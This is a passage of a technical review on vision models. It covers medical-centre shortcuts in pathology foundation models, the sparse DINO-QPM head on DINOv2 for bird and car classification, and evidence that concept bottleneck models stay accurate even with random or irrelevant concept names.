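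De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology encoders on 2,000 image patches, covering five cancer types and five sources. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar vectors and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

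adding up the counts over all patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type matters more than hospital. Only Virchow2 passed, with 1.2, and the lowest score was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. Linear classifiers could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2 the figures were 99% for the hospital and 83% for the cancer type.

Since a head could in principle ignore information about the hospital, de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that labels each patch by its nearest patches. With Phikon-v2, the closest patch responsible for an error came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, against 20% by chance. A linear classifier also did worse on the patches that this classifier got wrong because of the hospital.

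In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, published a finer measure for 20 encoders. For each patch, let a be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and b the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. Then

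margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

A negative margin means that an encoder's features reflect the hospital more than the diagnosis. The table gives results for some of the encoders on Camelyon, a dataset of lymph node images for recognising tumours. The accuracies are for classifiers that give each patch the label of the patches nearest to it.

| Encoder | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
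|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 23% |
| H0-mini | 96.9% | 92.6% | 0.17 | 18% |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.05 | 32% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 74% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but one has among the highest margins in the table and the other among the lowest, a difference that ordinary accuracy would not reveal. To test whether the margin matters for a head, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to complete. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, but it fell less for encoders with higher margins. The rank correlation for this relationship with the margin was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets when the test images came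 from familiar hospitals, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from new ones. In a similar test on whole prostate biopsies, classifiers on four other encoders lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy on average. These results are the most direct evidence that newer encoders still pass shortcuts on to linear heads.

These measures work only for shortcuts that someone has labelled. BiLRP can draw attention to an unsuspected shortcut, but it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does.

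### Whether the problem shrinks with scale

Larger encoders do seem less affected on average. PathoROB, a public benchmark that the Berlin research institute BIFOLD helped develop, covers 34 medical centres and uses a revised robustness index from 0 to 1. BIFOLD's 2026 account of the results for 20 encoders reports that larger models with more varied training data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. All 20 were affected, and classifiers could still identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and the correlation between robustness and the amount of training data as 0.692.

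In the newest measurements, 13 of Grisi's 20 encoders had a positive median margin on Camelyon, so *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) is too sweeping when it describes the research as showing that hospital and scanner remain more prominent than biology regardless of scale. But an encoder's size alone is a poor guide to its margin. Hibou-L has a much worse margin than its smaller version, Hibou-B, and H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate a larger one, does better than the far larger H-optimus-0. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology encoders on realistic image distortions and similarly found diminishing returns from size, with medium-sized models often matching the largest.

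Specialised training data does not reliably help either. DINOv2-B, a general image encoder, had a better median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was the worst at recognising tumours. Even after pathology training, some encoders evidently encoded more about the hospitals than about the difference between tumours and healthy tissue. DINOv2 is also the backbone for the bird classifier in the next section.

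Developers have had more success by training against the shortcut directly. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders to be less sensitive to scanners and stains (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). Every encoder's PathoROB score improved, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Accuracy on other pathology tasks mostly rose too, which suggests that the hospital information had been lowering it. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues also reduced signs of dataset-specific information by training a small add-on to the encoder with strongly altered images (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, 2026).

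For an interpretable head, it matters whether correcting the encoder's output would be enough. According to BIFOLD's account, such corrections substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate them. Filiot and colleagues tested the layers of H-optimus-0 on finding the same piece of tissue in images from different scanners. After fine-tuning, the model reached a given level of success about eight layers earlier. They take this as a sign that a full repair has to reach deep into the network. But fine-tuning has limits too. On Camelyon, it raised Phikon-v2's score from 0.02 to 0.70, but the older Phikon's only from 0.01 to 0.24.

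## Bird species from a sparse head on frozen DINOv2

None of the classifiers on CLIP or the pathology encoders had a readable head. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) adds one to DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels, and keeps the encoder frozen. The head scores each bird species or car model by adding up only five features, and it is slightly more accurate than the paper's linear probe. This makes DINO-QPM an unusually strong case for adding a readable head to a pretrained encoder, at least on accuracy.

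### From patches to five features

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. The main version in the study turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches, with 768 numbers per patch. It also outputs a summary vector for the whole image, known as the CLS token, which linear probes normally use. DINO-QPM ignores the summary vector and builds its prediction from the patches:

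1. A small four-layer network converts each patch's 768 numbers into 512 features. This gives every feature a map, a 16 × 16 grid of values showing where in the image it is active.
2. The head averages each map, which leaves one number per feature.
3. An ordinary linear layer predicts the class from the 512 averages. The small network and this layer train together for 40 passes through the data.
4. An optimisation program picks 50 of the 512 features and assigns five of them to each class.
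5. The small network trains for another 50 passes with the assignment fixed, so that its features adapt to the classes that now share them.

In the finished model, each class's score is the sum of its five features, with every weight equal to 1 and no added constant.

The selection method comes from Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, who developed it for networks trained from end to end. It is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity it maximises contains products of pairs of unknowns. Here the unknowns are yes-or-no choices, written as 1 or 0: whether to keep feature d (s_d), and whether to assign it to class c (w_cd). The program maximises

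Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

In the first sum, a_cd is the correlation between feature d and class c in the training images, so the sum rewards features that predict their classes. The second sum penalizes keeping two features, d and e, that correlate with the same classes. The third rewards features that are active in a small part of the image. The solution must contain exactly 50 features, with five assigned to each class, and no two classes may have the same five.

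Suppose features A and B correlate with crows at 0.60 and 0.58 but respond to nearly the same species, while feature C correlates at 0.40 and responds to different ones. The program may keep A and C, because the penalty for keeping both A and B can outweigh B's higher correlation. With ResNet-50, an older image network, Norrenbrock and colleagues usually solved a slightly relaxed version of the bird problem in under four hours. A three-day search improved the objective by 0.5% but did not improve accuracy.

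Each of the 200 bird species has five features drawn from a shared pool of 50, so a feature belongs to 20 species on average. This sharing is meant to stop a feature from becoming a detector for a single species.

### Brewer's Blackbird and Rusty Blackbird

In the trained model, Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird have four features in common. When the model compares the two species, the shared features cancel out:

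score(Brewer's) − score(Rusty) = feature 24 − the Rusty Blackbird's own fifth feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared features add up to 6.0, feature 24 is 1.5 and the other is 0.4. Brewer's Blackbird then scores higher, 7.5 to 6.4. The map of feature 24 is bright on the beak, which ornithologists use to tell these birds apart.

This explanation is exact from the patch features onward. Since the head only averages and adds, a user can divide a score among the 256 patches with nothing left over. But "beak" is a name that a reader gives to feature 24 after looking at its map. The map shows where the feature is active but not what it responds to, which could be the beak's shape, its colour or something else.

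The name may also be accurate only for some birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that QPM's features often respond to several unrelated things. One feature appeared to detect the red eye of the Bronzed Cowbird. Among very similar species, it was much more active when annotators had recorded a red eye. Across the whole dataset, this link mostly disappeared, because the feature also responded to other things in less similar species. They suggest that a feature may have one meaning within a group of similar classes and several meanings overall. They give only this example as evidence, but it is a reason to check a name like "beak" separately for each group of birds.

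Two other measurements are consistent with a more serious problem. Each DINO-QPM feature is almost purely on or off, with its values on the training images forming two groups that have essentially no overlap. The species that activates a feature most accounts, on average, for 6.3% of that feature's total activation, compared with 5% for a feature that switched on equally for 20 assigned species and no others. The small network could therefore be identifying the species first and then switching on that species' five assigned features as a code for it, which would be leakage. The same figures could also come from features that detect real body parts the 20 species share, and the paper has no test that would distinguish these explanations.

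### The accuracy comparison

CUB is a standard collection of bird photographs, and Stanford Cars is a similar collection covering 196 car models. The unconstrained head in the table is the small network after step 3, before the program selects any features.

| Model | Features per class | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on DINOv2's summary vector | 768 | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Unconstrained head on DINOv2's patches | 512 | 78.1% | 92.9% |
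| DINO-QPM | 5 | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| DINO-QPM with 40 features in total | 4 | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained end to end | 2,048 | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| QPM on ResNet-50 | 5 | 82.9% | 92.1% |

For ResNet-50, the five-feature limit lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on birds and 0.4 on cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured a larger drop, 1.9 points, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For DINOv2, the limit appears not to lower accuracy, but the comparison favors the readable head because it is nonlinear, while the probe is linear. By a rough count, the head's four-layer network has 11 million weights, while the bird probe has about 154,000. Adding layers considerably raised the accuracy of the five-feature model but made no measurable difference to the unconstrained one.

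The unconstrained head is not a fair baseline either. It did not get the second round of training or the penalty on total activation in the maps, and that penalty raised accuracy. A model with the same network, training and penalties but no limit on features would show how the limit affects accuracy, but Zimmermann and colleagues do not report one.

Zimmermann and colleagues' bird probe also scores lower than the published figure. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the encoder, gives 89.6% on birds and 88.2% on cars for a linear classifier on the same size of model. DINO-QPM is 1.3 points worse than that on birds and 5.8 points better on cars. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the gap on birds to the original evaluation, which could combine several layers of the encoder and add averaged patch vectors. DINO-QPM beats their own probe on birds by 0.4 points, or about 23 test images,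 which is close to the variation between training runs. The results support the view that this head loses little accuracy on these two datasets, but not that readability improves accuracy.

### A plausibility score of 95%

To check whether the maps highlight the bird, Zimmermann and colleagues add up the five maps of the predicted species and calculate

plausibility = (activation inside the bird's outline) / (total activation)

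The outlines come from human annotations and are widened by one patch, so that activity along the bird's edge counts as inside. The score is computed on training images. A map spread evenly over the image would get a score equal to the share of the image that the widened outline covers.

DINO-QPM scores 95.0%, compared with 82.9% for QPM on ResNet-50 and 42.6% for a heatmap of the linear probe. Part of the improvement comes from the penalty on map activation, which suppresses scattered background activity.

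But one variant scores even higher, with a plausibility of 99.2%, even though its maps play no part in the decision. It feeds DINOv2's summary vector through the small network and predicts the species from the result. It also runs the patches through the same network, but only to produce maps to display. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means less for this variant, because its features have no direct connection to its maps.

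The score therefore measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, as its name suggests, and cannot establish faithfulness, although a table in the supplement labels the same column "Faithfulness". DINO-QPM's maps are faithfully connected to its decisions because of the averaging step, and would be even if the plausibility score were 30%. Neither the score nor the averaging shows which pixels determined a patch's features.

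### What a patch vector contains

Each layer of a vision transformer mixes information from all the patches into every patch's vector, so the vector for a patch on the beak can also carry information about the tail or the branch under the bird.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured how much information a single patch vector can hold in the largest DINOv2 model. They were studying outliers, the roughly 2% of patch vectors that are far longer than the rest and mostly belong to plain background. They took one vector at random from each bird photograph and trained a linear classifier to name the species from it. The classifier was right 84.9% of the time with outliers and 18.6% with ordinary patches, compared with 91.3% with the summary vector. Ordinary patches still did well above the 0.5% expected by chance, although some of them would have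 shown part of the bird. The outliers contained less information than ordinary patches about their own position and pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A map could therefore highlight empty sky when the information had come from the bird.

To fix this, they added register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no part of the image and give the network somewhere else to store this information. The network discards them at its output. Models trained with registers had no outliers, and their maps were smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to add registers to a trained model without retraining it.

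Using a version of DINOv2 with registers raised DINO-QPM's accuracy on birds from 83.3% to 88.3% and its plausibility from 73.5% to 95.0%. It isn't clear that removing outliers explains these gains, because Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, and DINO-QPM uses a smaller one.

Patches still depend on the rest of the image when a model has registers. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, replaced registers with their average values in a small DINOv2 model. Replacing one of the four had almost no effect, but after they replaced a second, the similarity between the patch vectors and their original values fell to about 0.5. So the registers help shape the patch vectors that a head receives, even though the head never receives the registers.

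Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied the same size of DINOv2 as DINO-QPM uses, also with four registers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits vectors into a larger set of more readable features, to find out what a linear ImageNet classifier relies on. Some of the important features were active everywhere except on the object. A heatmap of such a feature would highlight the background even though the feature was evidence for the object. DINO-QPM's features are mostly active on the bird, so they do not follow this pattern, but the study shows that a feature in this encoder can be active in one part of an image and be evidence for something in another.

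### Different encoders under the same head

The head's accuracy varies widely with the encoder. The table compares it with that of the linear classifiers in *DINOv2*. Zimmermann and colleagues introduce a measure called patch contextualisation, which is the cosine similarity between the average patch vector and the summary vector, multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Published linear classifier, birds | DINO-QPM, birds | Patch contextualisation |
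|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 88.1% | 83.4% | 42.9 |
| DINOv2 Base | 89.6% | 88.3% | 43.9 |
| DINOv2 Large | 90.5% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| Original DINO, Base | – | 37.1% | 8.9 |

Linear classifiers improve steadily with the size of DINOv2, but DINO-QPM does best with the middle size. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the patches of DINOv2 Large and the original DINO contain too little information about the whole image. This can't fully explain the original DINO's 37.1%, because DINOv2 Large has even lower patch contextualisation and reaches 86.5%. A low value only means that two vectors point in different directions, so the small network might still extract the information. The original DINO also doesn't lack information about bird species, since a linear classifier on a version with smaller patches reaches 81.7%.

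If the head needs patches that contain plenty of information about the whole image, its accuracy depends on the same mixing that makes its maps hard to interpret. If each patch contained information about only its own pixels, the map of feature 24 would be much better evidence about the beak, but the classifier might be less accurate.

### How well people understand DINOv2's features

People can be wrong about what a feature represents even when its map looks clear. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on features extracted from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, using about 13,400 answers from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it was active and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active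 in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

In the table, a location score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
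| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. DINOv2 came last on location and agreement, yet people were more confident about its features than about any other model's. The exact ranking depends partly on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different one, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last, with ViT-B still first.

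A model's performance on image tasks did not predict how well people understood it. People tended to better understand models whose features were active in small, concentrated regions. The rank correlation was 0.91 for location, but six models are too few to establish the cause.

These were features of the encoder itself. DINO-QPM's small network produces new features, which the map penalty pushes to be concentrated, and these may well be easier to understand. However, Zimmermann and colleagues did not run a comparable test, and the high confidence in DINOv2's features is a reason not to accept the label "beak" just because the map looks convincing.

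### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Neither the DINO-QPM paper nor its supplement includes a shifted test set. The supplement discusses shortcuts using Least Flycatcher photographs that the unconstrained head classified correctly and DINO-QPM did not. It attributes the errors to DINO-QPM not using shortcuts. The evidence is heatmaps for selected images, and no one changed a background to see whether the prediction changed.

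Norrenbrock and colleagues did run such a test on the original QPM. They used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against one type of background in training images and random backgrounds in test images. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on uncropped photographs. A separate model was trained on each dataset. The sparse layer in the second row uses about five features per class but does not change the network's features.

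| Model | CUB | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 33.8% |
| Sparse layer on unchanged features | 75.0% | 35.6% |
| QPM | 82.9% | 64.7% |
| QPM with a preference for central features | 82.4% | 68.9% |

QPM nearly doubled accuracy on shifted backgrounds and lowered it by 1.3 points on ordinary ones. The sparse layer alone barely helped, so the benefit seems to depend on retraining the features after selecting them. The preference for central features added a little more, but a developer would have to suspect a problem with the backgrounds before choosing it.

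The transformers in the same study did not show this benefit. The next table gives accuracy on TravelingBirds after cropping the photographs to the bird, which removes much of the background. Swin is a family of vision transformers.

| Network | Unconstrained | QPM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 75.7% |
| Swin Tiny | 60.1% | 59.3% |
| Swin Small | 59.0% | 61.0% |

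This matters for DINO-QPM because DINOv2 is also a transformer. One possible reason for the difference is that features on the bird already contain information about the background, so a preference for localised features does not exclude that information. DINO-QPM also cannot retrain its encoder and can train only the small network on top.

On the other hand, DINOv2 may rely less on backgrounds to begin with. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) tests models on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. With DINOv2, accuracy for water birds on land was 96.7%, compared with 80.0% for the original DINO and 50.7% for CLIP. But telling water birds from land birds is much easier than separating 200 species, and a background is more likely to influence a decision when the birds look almost alike. TravelingBirds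 contains the same 200 species as CUB, so training DINO-QPM on it would directly test whether the model relies on backgrounds.

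## Concept bottlenecks that work with random words

A feature in DINO-QPM gets a name only when someone looks at its map, whereas a concept bottleneck starts with named concepts. Koh and colleagues' design required people to record which concepts appear in each training image, and few datasets have such records. Researchers have since used other pretrained models to supply the concept scores. The resulting bottlenecks are much easier to build, and some are nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier. But many would be nearly as accurate if their concept names were replaced with random words.

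### Building a bottleneck without concept labels

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced a widely used recipe:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, receives the name of each class and lists features that describe it. For birds, the list includes "a yellow head" and "orange legs".
2. CLIP turns every concept and every training image into a vector. The similarity of the two vectors becomes the image's score for that concept.
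3. A linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of a frozen backbone, which need not be CLIP.
4. A second linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck is a bottleneck that developers add to a trained, frozen network. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it makes the predictions itself. Some versions learn each concept from a separate collection of labelled images instead of using CLIP's scores. If the backbone is CLIP, developers can also use its vector for a phrase such as "orange legs" as the weights for that concept.

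Concept lists can include odd entries. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) points out that one label-free image classifier had "loud music" among its concepts.

### Two linear layers in a row

Suppose the backbone outputs d features and there are k concepts. The weights of the concept layer form a matrix W_c with k rows and d columns, and the weights of the final layer form a matrix W_f with one row per class. Leaving out constants,

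output = W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c

So the two layers together are a single linear classifier on the backbone's features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem and conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant.

That conclusion needs one more condition. The equation shows that every linear bottleneck is equivalent to some linear probe. The choice of concepts stops mattering only if the reverse is also true, so that for any probe with weights V there is a final layer with W_f W_c = V. This holds when W_c has full column rank, which means that different feature vectors always give different scores. It requires at least as many concepts as features. W_c then has a left inverse W_c⁺, a matrix for which W_c⁺W_c is the identity, and choosing W_f = V W_c⁺ gives

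W_f W_c = V W_c⁺ W_c = V

This does not depend on the concepts' names. Srivastava and colleagues prove that even a concept layer filled with random numbers almost surely has full column rank once k is at least d.

Here is an invented example with two features. A linear probe recognises trucks by checking whether 2f₁ − f₂ is positive. The bottleneck has two concepts from Roman law, with the scores

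"emperors" = f₁ + f₂

"magistrate" = f₁ − f₂

Adding and subtracting the scores recovers the features, and substituting them into the probe gives

2f₁ − f₂ = 0.5 × "emperors" + 1.5 × "magistrate"

| | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Features (f₁, f₂) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Probe output | 5 | −1 |
| "Emperors" score | 4 | 4 |
| "Magistrate" score | 2 | −2 |
| Bottleneck output | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

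For the truck, "emperors" contributes 2 and "magistrate" contributes 3. These contributions are exact, but they do not explain why the image shows a truck.

A bottleneck that reproduces a probe also reproduces its mistakes. If the probe recognises garbage trucks by their logos, the bottleneck will too, whatever its concepts are called.

### Fewer concepts than features

Using fewer concepts than features loses some information, but the task may not need it. The truck and the car both score 4 on "emperors", so no head can separate them using that concept alone, but they score 2 and −2 on "magistrate", which is enough for a head to separate them easily.

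Srivastava and colleagues calculate how well a random concept layer can imitate a probe with weights w when k is less than d:

expected squared error ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features and 128 random concepts, the bound is three quarters of what it would be with no concepts at all. It limits how far the outputs can drift from the probe's outputs, though, and a classifier can tolerate some drift before it changes its answer.

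In practice, far fewer than d concepts may be enough, because a network's features tend to vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the features all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly. They also tested random concept layers on images of birds and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Concept layers trained with meaningful names were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

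The number of concepts varies widely between real models. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared label-free bottlenecks on three datasets. The ImageNet model had 4,523 concepts for 2,048 features, enough to meet the condition on the number of concepts. The bird model had 208 concepts for 512 features, and the skin-lesion model had only 35 for 2,048.

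A sparse final layer restricts the model in a different way. If each class can use only five concepts, each row of W must be a combination of five rows of W_c, even if the model has thousands of concepts. A random concept layer then cannot reproduce most probes.

### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the linearity problem on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used a ResNet-50 backbone and three sets of concepts: a relevant list from GPT-3, words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs". For scoring, they used the vision-language model SAIL instead of CLIP.

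The linear bottleneck's accuracy was above 85% with both the Roman law terms and the random strings, compared with 88.0% with relevant concepts and 91.3% for a linear probe on the same backbone. The model's accuracy is hardly evidence that a score called "wheels" tracks wheels, since it would be almost as high if the score were called "yeoxs". The scores for relevant concepts may still track what they name.

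### A non-linear concept layer

The first remedy that Tapli and colleagues propose is to compute the scores in two steps with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

scores = W₂ ReLU(W₁ f(x))

With this change, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, which shows that accuracy depends on the concept set. But the model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate, so the one with random strings must still have been right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The scores for random strings therefore still carried a lot of information about the class.

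The algebra suggests why. The output is now W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ f(x)), and W_f W₂ is again a single matrix. If W₂ has full column rank, the final layer can reproduce any linear classifier on the hidden layer, ReLU(W₁ f(x)), whatever the concepts are called, so the same problem recurs one layer later. Accuracy probably fell because training the hidden layer to predict scores for random strings could discard class information that did not help with that task.

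A ReLU does not have to remove any information. Because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, a wide enough hidden layer can pass on every feature unchanged. Schmalwasser and colleagues make a similar point about invertible functions such as tanh, which a flexible enough final layer can undo.

Whether a score matches its name depends on what the concept layer learned from its training labels, and making the score non-linear does not change this. In the marker example, a non-linear "opacity" score could still follow the metal letter.

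### Testing the concepts before training

The second proposal is a check on the concept list itself. For each image, Tapli and colleagues take the 100 concepts with the highest scores from the vision-language model, convert the scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀₀ log p₁₀₀)

The maximum is 4.605, which occurs when all 100 concepts have the same probability. A lower value means a few concepts stand out, as we would hope if the list suits the images. The table gives averages over all images.

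| Concept set | ImageNet100, SAIL | Birds, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 4.479 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.480 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.555 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the test ranks the lists sensibly. With CLIP, the Roman law terms tie with the relevant concepts on ImageNet100 and rank above real bird attributes on birds. This is a serious weakness because label-free bottlenecks most often use CLIP. The test also uses only the vision-language model's scores, so it cannot detect a concept layer that later learns something else.

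### Learning from a linear probe

The third proposal addresses the accuracy that the ReLU costs. During training, the final layer also learns to imitate the outputs of a linear probe on the same backbone, a technique called distillation. These are the results on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts:

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
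| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

Distillation recovers a little over half of the 5.7 points that the non-linear layer loses. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it raises the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the probe's 47.3%.

Distillation may also make the scores harder to trust. The probe has no concepts, so training a model to imitate it may encourage leakage. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that leakage in distilled models needs further study.

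### Accuracy at five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues take a different approach and limit how many concepts the final layer can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in W_f) / (number of classes)

A model for 200 bird species with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 non-zero weights. Training gradually relaxes the sparsity penalty until the model is close to the chosen NEC, and the smallest weights are then removed. DINO-QPM uses five features for every species, so it also has an NEC of 5.

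The limit makes short explanations more faithful to the model. Developers often show users only the five most important concepts for a prediction, even if the model uses many more. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. The same cut changed 81% of predictions for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, two similar designs, but 0.12% for their own model, VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

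They also compared models at an NEC of 5 with an untrained concept layer with random weights. VLG-CBM differs from the label-free method mainly in using an object detector to find the concepts in the training images.

| Backbone and dataset | Random concept layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
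| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit separates trained concepts from random ones, as intended. In the last row, however, the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points. The ResNet-18 in that row had already been trained on the bird species, so its features probably separate them well enough that a few random mixtures can identify most birds. With CLIP, which had no such training, the random layer is right only a quarter of the time. The protection from a limit of five therefore depends on the backbone.

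A low NEC can also fail for a different reason. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and retrained the model. It came close to the original classifier's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because VLG-CBM, when labeling its training images, assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in images of those species. A concept assigned to one species can therefore be labeled present only in images of that species. Learning to detect "bird pizza" is then almost the same as learning to detect the species, and a single weight is enough to turn the concept into a species prediction. DINO-QPM's on-off features raised a similar worry.

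When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words when the model used few concepts. Limiting the number of concepts is therefore most informative when the model is compared with a version of itself trained with random words.

### The accuracy cost that remains

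Concept bottlenecks can lose very little accuracy when the number of concepts per class isn't tightly limited. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) rewrites each CLIP image vector as a weighted sum of the text vectors of a few concepts and discards the remainder. The resulting model averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.4% for a linear probe. Such a small loss is not surprising given the algebra above, and it is weak evidence about the quality of the concepts.

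Accuracy falls more when predictions have to depend on about five concepts. De Santis and colleagues measure the average number of concepts needed to make up 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class's score. This measure allows a larger vocabulary than NEC does, as long as each decision depends on only a few concepts. The table gives accuracy when that average is five.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
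|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, all images searched | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The label-free models lose between 14 and 19 points. M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues' own design, loses 3.0 points on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. It extracts its concepts from the backbone with a sparse autoencoder instead of generating them with a language model. GPT-4.1 then names each concept and marks whether it is present in about 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. Label quality matters a great deal, as accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8% when an open-source model replaced GPT-4.1.

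These figures may understate how much accuracy is lost by using concepts that mean what their names say. On birds, M-CBM was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five per prediction, but about equally accurate with either when it used ten or more. Even with five concepts, some of its accuracy could come from leakage, because models trained on random words still did far better than chance.

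*AnyBottle* (2026) reports an even smaller loss of accuracy. With small sets of selected concepts, it matched the accuracy of the original black-box model on four of six datasets and came within two points on the other two, which cover dog breeds and skin lesions. The skin lesion task needed the most concepts, about half of the active features in its sparse autoencoder.

Taking concepts from the backbone improves accuracy, but it could turn the backbone's shortcuts into named concepts. De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to check whether a bottleneck learned its concepts from spurious correlations.

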